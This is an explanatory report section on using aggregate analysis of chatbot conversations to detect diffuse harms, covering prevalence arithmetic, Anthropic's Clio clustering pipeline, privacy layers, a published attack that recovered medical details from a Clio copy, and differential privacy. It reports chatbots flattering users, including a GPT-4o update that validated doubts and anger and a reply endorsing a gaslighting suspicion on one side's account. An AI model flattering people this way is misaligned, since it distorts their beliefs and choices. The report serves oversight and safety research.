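# Aggregate usage analysis for detecting population-level harms from deployed AI

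## What aggregate usage analysis is meant to catch

Aggregate usage analysis is the automated study of many conversations between people and AI systems at once. It produces groups, rates and trends, whereas a human reviewer would report individual cases. Companies that run chatbots hold enormous numbers of conversation records, and several now publish analyses of them. Some of this work describes what people use chatbots for, and some looks for harms too slight or ambiguous to show in any single exchange. This section covers those harms.

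Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her partner keeps his phone face down, comes home late, and insists that she misremembers a quarrel from last week. She asks whether he is gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own memory). The chatbot replies that this does sound like gaslighting and that she is right to trust her instincts. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, gives almost the same case as an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people or praise them more than the facts warrant.

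The reply could be correct, since he may well be lying to her. A reviewer who reads the transcript has only her side of the story, as the chatbot did, and so has no firm basis for marking the answer wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) notes that personal questions have no reference answers to check against, which makes this kind of sycophancy hard to judge from one query. OpenAI likewise writes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations.

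Tests before release can miss the behaviour too. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), evaluations on fixed datasets had generally looked good, and people in a small trial with real users seemed to like the new model. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began to withdraw the update because of what it saw in two days of monitoring early use and feedback. A less conspicuous change, such as a chatbot agreeing only a little too readily, might never produce such a reaction.

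Experiments suggest that even slightly too much agreement can matter. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version modified to be sycophantic, the others to a version modified not to be. On seven-point scales, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better. The study measured intentions straight after the chat and deliberately used fairly low-stakes conflicts, so it does not establish how many people failed to apologise as a result. But it does show that such an effect appears as a difference between two averages, since nobody could tell from the transcripts which participants would otherwise have apologised.

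This can happen without the model deceiving anyone or having any aim, because people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and developers train models partly on approval. The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the shift.

### The arithmetic of scale

Take a pattern that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day:

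100,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 100,000 occurrences a day.

A reviewer who read 200 of those conversations, picked at random, would have about an 82% chance of seeing no instance. Reading 1,000 would still leave a 37% chance. A reviewer who did come across one would see something like the gaslighting exchange and have no particular reason to stop at it.

The figures are plausible. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and rated 0.076% as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. On the same assumption of 100 million conversations a day, that rate gives about 76,000 a day. Among moderate and severe cases together, the distorted beliefs were most commonly about what a third party thinks or feels, and the absent partner is such a third party. ChatGPT alone is larger than the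 assumption might suggest. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, count 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 and put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection, which is roughly 50 million messages a day.

However, this multiplication gives only the number of times a behaviour occurs. Estimating how many people are harmed also requires knowing the share of occurrences that leave someone worse off. At 100,000 occurrences a day, a share of 1 in 100 means 1,000 people harmed each day, while a share of 1 in 100,000 means one. Conversation records alone do not provide this share, and much of the disagreement about how seriously to take large counts comes from different assumptions about it.

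### Markers, rates and signals

A diffuse harm is small or ambiguous in each conversation but matters when summed over many people or over time. The arithmetic above sums over people. Harm can also add up over time when the same person keeps returning. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated instances compound, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that the belief helped produce. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports another slow effect of this kind, on how people experience interacting with one another.

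Because analysts mostly can't see the harm itself, they count markers, which are observable features of a conversation that they treat as signs of possible harm. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) defines eight, all of them things a chatbot does in its replies, such as promising to agree with the user whatever happens or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. According to the paper, one affectionate or flattering reply may be benign, while repeated or escalating ones may not be, and a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual user. In practice, analysts count markers with a classifier, a model that labels each message or conversation as showing the marker or not.

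Prevalence is the share of conversations, messages or users that show a marker in a stated period. A count can mislead without its denominator, the total number exposed. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily ChatGPT messages grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. If the number of messages showing a marker had tripled over that year, the marker's prevalence would have fallen by about half.

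The same set of conversations can also look common or rare depending on the denominator. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of the conversations in which people asked for guidance about relationships. These relationship conversations made up 12% of all requests for personal guidance, which in turn made up about 6% of the sample. Sycophantic relationship advice therefore appeared in about 0.18% of the whole sample. The 25% figure measures how the model behaves when the subject comes up, and the 0.18% figure measures how much of the total traffic is affected.

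As in drug-safety monitoring, a signal is a pattern in monitoring data that suggests a possible new harm and calls for investigation. It does not prove a cause. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that markers of disempowerment became more frequent over 2025 in conversations that users had submitted as feedback, but one possible explanation they give is a change in who was submitting feedback.

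### Messages, conversations and users

Analysts can count a marker by message, by conversation or by user, and the three rates can differ widely. For example, ten users might each hold five conversations in a week, with ten chatbot messages in each conversation. If a classifier flags ten of those messages, spread across five conversations belonging to two users, the marker's prevalence is 2% of messages (10 of 500), 10% of conversations (5 of 50) and 20% of users (2 of 10).

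The same ten flagged replies could also fall quite differently:

| Where the ten flagged replies fall | Messages | Conversations | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five conversations, two users | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| One conversation, one user | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Ten conversations, one for each user | 2% | 20% | 100% |

The middle row might represent a person in serious trouble whom the chatbot is making worse. The bottom row looks more like a mild habit of the model that everyone encounters once a week. An analyst could not tell them apart from the messages alone.

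Markers do cluster in real conversations. Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors over 705 conversations from a study of delusion-linked chatbot use. After a reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely to show it as the behaviour's overall rate would predict (excluding one behaviour too rare to estimate). The dataset is far from typical traffic, but the result is a reason not to assume that flagged replies fall at random when converting a message rate into a conversation rate.

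Published figures show similar gaps between the share of users and the share of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. For suicidal thinking they are 0.15% and 0.05%, but the message figure includes implicit indicators while the user figure includes only explicit ones. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.07% of that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in method can change the numbers substantially.

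The share of users flagged also depends on the length of the period. One flagged message is enough to count a user, so extending the period from a week to a month will usually raise the share of users flagged, while the share of messages flagged may not change.

The way a sample is drawn can determine whether its percentages describe messages, conversations or users. A random draw of messages gives the heaviest users the most weight. Chatterji and colleagues therefore drew one sample in proportion to message volume and another with no more than six messages from each user. Anthropic began its guidance study with a million conversations and filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated set of usage statistics, mainly reports shares of messages. Comparing percentages across these sources requires first checking what each is a percentage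 of.

### Exploring, measuring and enforcing

Exploratory analysis is for cases where, unlike those discussed so far, nobody has a marker in mind. The analyst groups conversations by similarity and looks through the groups for anything unexpected. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system of the same name that works this way. The paper calls the system's targets "unknown unknowns" and contrasts it with tests that can only check for issues someone has thought of. If no one had ever heard of sycophancy, an analyst might first notice it in a large group of conversations about users' suspicions about their partners.

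To measure a harm, researchers first write down a definition, then have a classifier apply it to a sample and report the prevalence. In its work on distress, OpenAI defined the potential harms before measuring them. Others can question the resulting number, and the company can track it from month to month, but it covers only what the definition covers.

Exploration and measurement inform each other. A pattern found through exploration can be defined and then measured, preferably on fresh data, because a pattern noticed for its size in one sample will tend to be smaller in the next. Sharma and colleagues instead measured first, then clustered the conversations their classifiers had rated moderate or severe, to find out what was happening in them.

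Enforcement, which looks for accounts that have broken the rules, is a separate activity, though it can use the same tools. Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it switches off some of the privacy protections and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. People review the cases, since the company takes no automated action on clusters alone. With diffuse harm, there is usually nobody to act against. The woman who asked about her partner broke no rule, and if anything needs correcting, it is the model.

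### What the records contain

A provider's records include the text of both sides of a conversation, the time it took place, and the name of the model that replied. Account data can add the country of registration, the subscription plan, and the age the user gave. Users also rate some conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Other attributes are estimates, such as gender, which OpenAI does not collect and infers from users' first names.

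Research samples cover less than the full usage records. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18, or were logged out, along with deleted conversations and business-plan accounts. A pattern concentrated among teenagers would barely show up in data like these.

The larger gap is what happens outside the chat. The records do not include the partner's version of events, whether the woman confronted him, or what a friend would have told her if she had asked one instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts in its own study cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have turned to. People occasionally return to say they regret following the advice, and Sharma and colleagues searched for such remarks. They treat the rates they found as a lower bound, because people can act on bad advice without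 realising it, and those who do realise may never tell the chatbot.

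## Clustering conversations to find unexpected patterns

An analyst who has no marker in mind still needs a way to look through a million conversations. Clio has a model write a short summary of each one, sorts the summaries into clusters by meaning, and shows the analyst each cluster's name and size. One person can read a few thousand names, but choices at every step affect whether a diffuse harm shows up among them.

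### Drawing the sample

Tamkin and colleagues usually start from a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. They either sample conversations directly, which gives short and long ones the same chance of selection, or sample individual replies by the model, which favors long conversations because they contain more replies. When they sample replies, they keep only the latest sampled reply from each conversation, together with everything that came before it.

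Suppose 1% of conversations contain 40 replies and the rest contain 2. If an analyst samples conversations directly, 1% of the sample will be long conversations. If the analyst instead samples one reply in a thousand, a two-reply conversation has about a 0.2% chance of entering the sample, and a forty-reply conversation has about a 3.9% chance. Long conversations then make up about a sixth of the sample.

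Reply sampling would therefore suit a search for harms that build up over a long conversation, although its percentages do not describe the typical conversation. The paper's overview of a million conversations and its analysis of safety classifiers both used direct sampling. With either method, Clio summarises each conversation separately, so it would not show one person's beliefs shifting across separate chats over several weeks.

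An analyst can also narrow the sample before clustering by using a model to answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation and keeping only those where the answer is yes.

### From conversation to cluster

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the next steps with examples from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations that its creators collected by offering free access to OpenAI models. In one example, the user pasted in a quiz question about which issue the American colonists did not have with England. The question ended with "(1 Point)".

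Clio first extracts facets from each conversation. A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a model reads the transcript and answers a question about it, most often "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered these questions, with instructions to use at most two sentences and leave out all names. For the quiz question, it wrote that the user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about historical events involving the colonies and England.

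The summary omits "(1 Point)", a label that suggests the user copied the question from a graded test. A teacher might well care about that, but the summariser's task was to state what the user wanted, which didn't depend on the points.

Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The numbers work like coordinates, so texts with similar meanings lie close together. The embedding model in the paper, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces 768 numbers for each summary. The summary about the colonies should land near summaries of other quiz questions and far from summaries of requests for help with a broken dishwasher.

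The next step, k-means clustering, divides these points into k clusters, where the analyst sets k. It looks for the division with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters:

J = Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖², for j = 1, …, k

Here Cⱼ is cluster j, x is the embedding of one summary in it, and μⱼ is the average of the embeddings in that cluster. The standard algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. J never increases from one step to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a division that is not the best possible, and the result depends on where the centres started.

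The formula also shows why small groups tend to be absorbed into larger clusters. Suppose 10,000 summaries about debugging code form one cluster, with an average squared distance of 0.5 from its centre, and splitting the cluster in two would reduce the average to 0.4. The split would lower J by 1,000. Suppose also that 20 summaries about something unusual lie at a squared distance of 1.5 from their nearest centre. Giving them their own centre would lower J by at most 30. If only one more centre is available, k-means will split the debugging cluster and leave the 20 unusual conversations in a cluster that is mostly about something else. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can group rare topics badly and is not useful for finding a single extreme case.

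A larger k, the number of clusters, leaves more centres for small groups. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset and often uses many thousands of clusters, but it does not publish the values because people running coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice. This precaution is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from working out how common a harm must be to get its own cluster.

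### Names, hierarchy and map

The clusters are so far only sets of points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet names and describes each one. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that lie closest to its centre. It then writes a description and a name of at most ten words that should fit the first set and not the second. It named the cluster containing the quiz question "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics".

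Since there can be thousands of such names, Clio builds a hierarchy over them, one level at a time:

1. It embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters, then uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each, because the full list may be too long for the model to read at once.
2. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposes broader categories. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that clusters on a border are neither overlooked nor counted twice.
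3. Claude merges proposals from different neighbourhoods that are nearly the same.
4. Claude assigns each cluster to the category that fits it best, from a list in shuffled order so that position does not influence the choice.
5. Claude renames each category according to the clusters that ended up in it.

The process repeats until only a manageable number of top-level categories remain. With L levels in total, the target size of each level, nₗ, follows a fixed ratio to the level below:

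nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top-level categories and three levels, the ratio between successive levels is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

The quiz question moved up from its base cluster to "Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects", and then to "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development". The middle category no longer mentions history, and the top one doesn't mention questions either. Someone who saw only the top level would have no reason to think of copied test questions.

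The analyst sees the result as a tree or a two-dimensional map, on which similar conversations lie near one another. Colours can show how fast each cluster is growing, or a facet such as the language or the share of conversations in which Claude refused. In ordinary research use, the analyst cannot open the conversations themselves, and Clio drops clusters with too few users.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Summarising the conversations costs $45.00, naming the clusters $3.75 and building the hierarchy $0.06. Answering one more open-ended question about every conversation would add roughly $45 to $50 on the same assumptions, so cost is unlikely to be why a large company doesn't ask about a particular harm.

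### How well Clio recovers known topics

Tamkin and colleagues checked the steps by hand and also tested Clio on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew in advance.

| Check | Material | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary reflects the conversation | 200 conversations, half of them flagged by safety systems | 96% accurate |
| Conversation belongs in its cluster | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 97% |
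| Cluster name fits its contents | The same 183 clusters | 99% for random conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
| Name of a higher-level category fits | 183 categories | 97% |
| Conversation lands in its known topic | 19,476 ordinary synthetic conversations, 20 topics | 94% |
| Conversation lands in its known topic | 19,488 concerning synthetic conversations, 18 topics | 84% |

For the synthetic tests, the researchers wrote a list of broad topics, and Claude generated narrower subtopics and then conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered these without help, and Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the researchers' topics. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every language, compared with 5% for random guessing among 20 topics.

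The 94% therefore measures how well Clio sorts conversations into broad categories it has been given. When Clio also had to create the categories, the results were mostly sensible but less tidy. For example, many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score on the concerning set partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the clustering and the quality of the test conversations.

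Other evidence suggests that Clio describes common activities well. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic researchers matched conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks, first one by one and then using only Clio's clusters. The two methods gave similar answers to broad questions, such as how much use falls under each type of occupation.

These results provide little evidence about how well clustering finds rare or ambiguous harms. Each synthetic topic had roughly a thousand conversations, all of which Claude wrote to be about that topic. A harm present in 1 of every 1,000 conversations would have appeared in about 19 conversations in total, and missing all 19 would have reduced accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

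The concerning set is also limited because its topics, which included questions about making illegal drugs and about dangerous home medical procedures, were enough to reveal the problem. In the gaslighting example, the topic is ordinary, and any problem lies in how the chatbot answered. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the published accuracy figures for questions of this kind, because those figures cover only facets that describe a conversation's topic. The original paper did not validate facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state.

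### What Clio found in safety work

The most convincing case involved spam. In late September 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Another cluster contained requests for sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using the same elaborate prompt structure. A third finding led to accounts reselling access to Claude.

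Anthropic also used Clio to watch for problems when it was unsure what to expect. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped improve safeguards and led to action against some accounts, but do not describe any particular harm that testers had missed.

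Before the 2024 US election, a model picked out conversations related to American politics, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Many were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. Others led to further Clio runs, some manual review and the removal of accounts. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as generating campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. The exercise was therefore useful for enforcement, but it is fairly weak evidence that clustering finds harms nobody had thought of.

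The third use was to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. Cluster averages often agree more closely than ratings of single conversations, so the correlation does not measure how often the two methods agreed on individual conversations.

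The concern ratings and the classifiers' flags were more informative where they disagreed. Clusters with low concern ratings but many flags contained innocent users, including people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with security questions, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics. Clusters with high ratings but few flags suggested that the classifiers may have missed conversations they should have flagged. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

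The researchers treated Claude's ratings as the correct answer, although the ratings could be wrong. On 200 conversations, they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human judgments, but safety systems had already flagged half of those conversations, which probably made the concerning ones easier to recognize.

Almost all of these findings concern misuse, or classifiers built to catch it. The spam case resembles diffuse harm in that the problem was invisible in any single conversation, but it was easy to cluster because many accounts made nearly the same request. People who receive slightly too much agreement don't make similar requests. They may be asking about a partner, a business plan or a poem, and the requests themselves are reasonable.

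The concern rating would not have helped much here either. Its example for a score of 1 is a chat about favourite books, for 2 a heated but civil political debate, and for 5 an explicit threat of violence. A conversation in which a chatbot too readily told a worried woman she was right about her partner would probably score a 1 or a 2.

Comparing two imperfect measures across clusters could still detect diffuse harm. For example, an analyst could plot a classifier's scores for excessive agreement against users' own ratings and examine the clusters where the two diverge. But someone would first have to decide to measure agreement.

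### How the question shapes the clusters

The method's main weakness is that someone has to choose a question for the summariser. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this question determines what goes into the summaries, and therefore which conversations end up close together. Summaries of users' requests, for example, produce clusters of similar requests. Anything the question leaves out cannot influence the clustering, because the embedding model receives only the summaries.

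The paper's cost estimate assumes 100,000 conversations in 1,000 clusters of 100 each. If the chatbot agrees too readily in 2% of conversations, spread evenly over every topic, each cluster contains about two of them. The model that names a cluster sees 50 of its 100 summaries, so on average it sees the summary of one affected conversation. That summary will read something like "the user wanted to know whether their partner was gaslighting them", which leaves out how the chatbot responded. The analyst therefore gets 1,000 accurate cluster names, none of which mentions the problem.

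Now suppose we ask a different question about the same conversations: "Does the assistant agree with the user without good grounds, and if so about what?" The 2,000 answers would resemble one another and could fill about 20 clusters.

Colouring the map by a second facet only partly solves this. Clusters about relationship advice would stand out if the excessive agreement were concentrated there, but if it were spread evenly, every cluster would show about 2% and have the same colour. The overall total would still reveal the problem, but only because somebody had already thought to measure excessive agreement.

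Clio can therefore find "unknown unknowns" only in the sense of unexpected answers to a question that somebody chose to ask. The spam network was one such answer, and it turned up because the question was what users wanted.

Rare harms are hard to find by clustering, even with a well-chosen question. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found for severe distortion of beliefs about reality, 100,000 conversations would contain about 76 cases. That is fewer conversations than an average cluster contains, and the cases would probably not be similar enough to form their own cluster.

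### Asking about harm directly

Anthropic has learned that asking what went wrong in each conversation produces errors in the other direction. In August 2026 it renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and described a pilot in which outside researchers wrote their own questions. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and each studied about 250,000 conversations.

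The Oxford group also looked beyond topics, at how people seemed to feel and how Claude behaved. Anthropic reports that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Questions like these are much more relevant to detecting diffuse harm than questions about topics, although this pattern does not show whether Claude influenced the users or the users influenced Claude.

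A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will answer even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. If someone has only asked for book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they prefer sitting still and so dislike running. Similarly, a model asked to criticise Claude's behaviour will criticise it even in a good conversation. Clusters built from such answers overstate how often things go wrong and how seriously.

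The naming step can exaggerate further. The model is instructed to describe harmful behaviour specifically and, when it builds the hierarchy, to slightly prefer names that describe such behaviour. Anthropic found that the model could label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". An analyst who reads only the names could easily think the clusters revealed a serious problem.

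Such mistakes are also hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the results from one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

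Cluster sizes can also mislead. Two runs on the same data give different clusters because the models' wording varies each time. A run can split one behaviour across several clusters or combine several small topics in one. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. A cluster may therefore double in size between two runs without any change in what people or the model did.

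Anthropic recommends either giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering. It advises estimating prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, and using clusters to look more closely at what each category contains.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) uses an approach close to selecting conversations before clustering them. The researchers simulated conversations with people in crisis, based on real cases, and had a model judge whether each reply made things worse, made no difference or helped. They then clustered the harmful replies, so the groups described ways a chatbot fails. They chose the number of main clusters using the silhouette score, a published measure of how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Because the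 conversations were simulated, the clusters can help researchers decide what to look for in real records, but can't show how common it is.

### Other versions of the method

Several other projects have adapted Clio's design, and most still depend on the question asked, as Clio does. *Urania* (2025) keeps k-means but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. To do this, it outputs only keywords that several conversations share.

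*Kura*, an open-source library inspired by Clio, is for companies that want to understand their own chatbot's users. Its documentation suggests looking for features that confuse users and requests for new features. A product team that looks only for these will get clusters of complaints and requests, and could miss a chatbot that flatters its users, because users who enjoy the flattery are unlikely to complain.

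An open-source replication of Clio is more useful to outside researchers. *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) presents a version that runs on a user's own computer and clusters text by whatever facets the user defines. The published example uses Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to process about 400,000 conversations. Readers can open individual conversations as well as browse the clusters, so they can check whether a cluster with an alarming name contains anything alarming. Outside researchers using Anthropic Insights cannot do this.

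## Protecting users' privacy and what it costs in detection

Anthropic keeps outside researchers from opening the conversations behind a cluster because people tell Claude about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The same protections hide some patterns from anyone looking for harm. They have little effect on detecting common patterns but make rare or thinly spread ones much harder to find.

### Clio's four layers

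Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person, and also anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Clio has four layers of protection for such information:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns.
2. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
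3. The model that names and describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model reads the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

If the woman who asked about gaslighting mentioned her partner's name and employer, the first model should leave out both and summarize the conversation as something like "the user asked whether their partner was manipulating them". The analyst sees only the description of the whole cluster, not this summary.

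The first layer already removes some useful detail. Summaries omit proper nouns such as brand names, so conversations in which the chatbot repeats a false claim about one brand of diet pill look like any other conversations about diet pills. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their protections may keep them from noticing some important clusters, including discussions of public figures and organisations.

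For its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic added a manual check. Staff read every cluster description for quality, privacy or safety problems, and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

### Testing the layers

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model, the auditor, rate texts from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). They counted texts rated 1 or 2 as private. A request for a jingle for a named start-up would get a 2. A request for an email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, would get a 3, because it only narrows the writer down to several thousand people.

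In a run on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries produced by the first layer. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5 for privacy and the rest scored 4, so the fourth layer had nothing left to remove.

The researchers also tested the auditor on 1,237 examples. They collected 607 harmless ones from real clusters and made the other 630 by inserting fictional private details into harmless descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of them correctly, which is good evidence that it works on cluster descriptions. The result is weaker support for the 10% and 1.5% figures, which come from other kinds of text. Inserted details may also be easier to spot than ones that slipped through by accident.

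None of this guarantees what another run will reveal. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations each, as in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 descriptions. Even with no leaks found in 50 descriptions, the true leak rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The layers could also fail together. Three of the four depend on a language model detecting private information, and if one model fails to flag a local nickname that identifies someone, the others may miss it too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They did not attempt a formal guarantee because such guarantees are hard to apply to the free text that Clio publishes.

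Ordinary conversations are an easy test of privacy protections because nobody in them is trying to defeat the system. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of synthetic target chats. They reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring mitigations, including better filtering and tighter access.

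Anthropic has also had outsiders check its published results. It gave the clusters from the 2026 pilot to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive wording in its description. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

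Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit assumed too weak an adversary, an outsider who works only from published material. They argue that researchers who are given access have more opportunity and motive than such an outsider. Anthropic considered stronger adversaries and judged that their attacks were possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. The audit did not test those adversaries, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

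### Planting secrets to see whether they leak

Another way to test for leaks is to plant the private information, so that nobody has to judge what counts as private. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 single-turn conversations on 24 topics. Each had a 60% chance of containing canaries, which are invented identifying strings such as email addresses and phone numbers. Mehta then clustered the conversations, summarised each cluster, and counted a leak whenever a canary appeared word for word in a summary.

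The main test used summaries that quoted example conversations. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) leaked at least one, but only 51 of the 1,835 canary instances (2.8%) leaked. The 96.2% is the risk that a published summary exposes somebody, while the 2.8% is closer to the risk for any one person whose details are in the data.

Mehta then withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern-matching to remove strings that looked like email addresses, phone numbers, ZIP codes or canaries. After that, no canary leaked. Mehta applied both defences at once, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The pattern-matching probably prevented most of the leaks, because a size limit can't stop the summary of a large cluster from quoting someone's email address. It also had an advantage in this test because its patterns were written to match the planted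 strings.

The defences reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 withheld clusters contained 136 canary instances, about 7% of the total, and since Mehta planted canaries at random, they probably contained about 7% of the conversations. An analyst would have lost 41% of the clusters to protect a small fraction of the data. That is a serious loss for someone looking for unexpected behaviour, which is likely to start in small clusters.

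Like Clio, Mehta's pipeline uses k-means clustering and a minimum cluster size, but it clusters unsummarised conversations by their words and then quotes them directly. Clio's descriptions come from a model that is given only summaries, from which another model should already have removed the names. The 96.2% is therefore a reason to avoid quoting users, but it doesn't estimate Clio's leak rate. Mehta also counted only exact matches, while Clio is more likely to leak through a paraphrase that makes someone recognisable without naming them.

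### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on recognising private information. It compares two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them contains one extra record, such as the woman's conversation about her partner. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

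Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stricter privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including her conversation can make any published result at most 1.105 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the factor. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so when ε and δ are small, a reader of the results can learn little about whether her conversation was in the data, whatever else they know about her.

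For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has the density

f(x) = (ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|)

One conversation changes a count by at most 1, and moving this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the bound the definition requires.

Sentences are harder, since nobody can add Laplace noise to a cluster description. The Google researchers who developed *Urania* get round this by writing each description from keywords that they have chosen using noisy counts:

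1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model converts the summary to numbers, much as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces cluster centres, and the pipeline assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
3. The pipeline adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The pipeline adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
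5. A model writes the description from those keywords alone.

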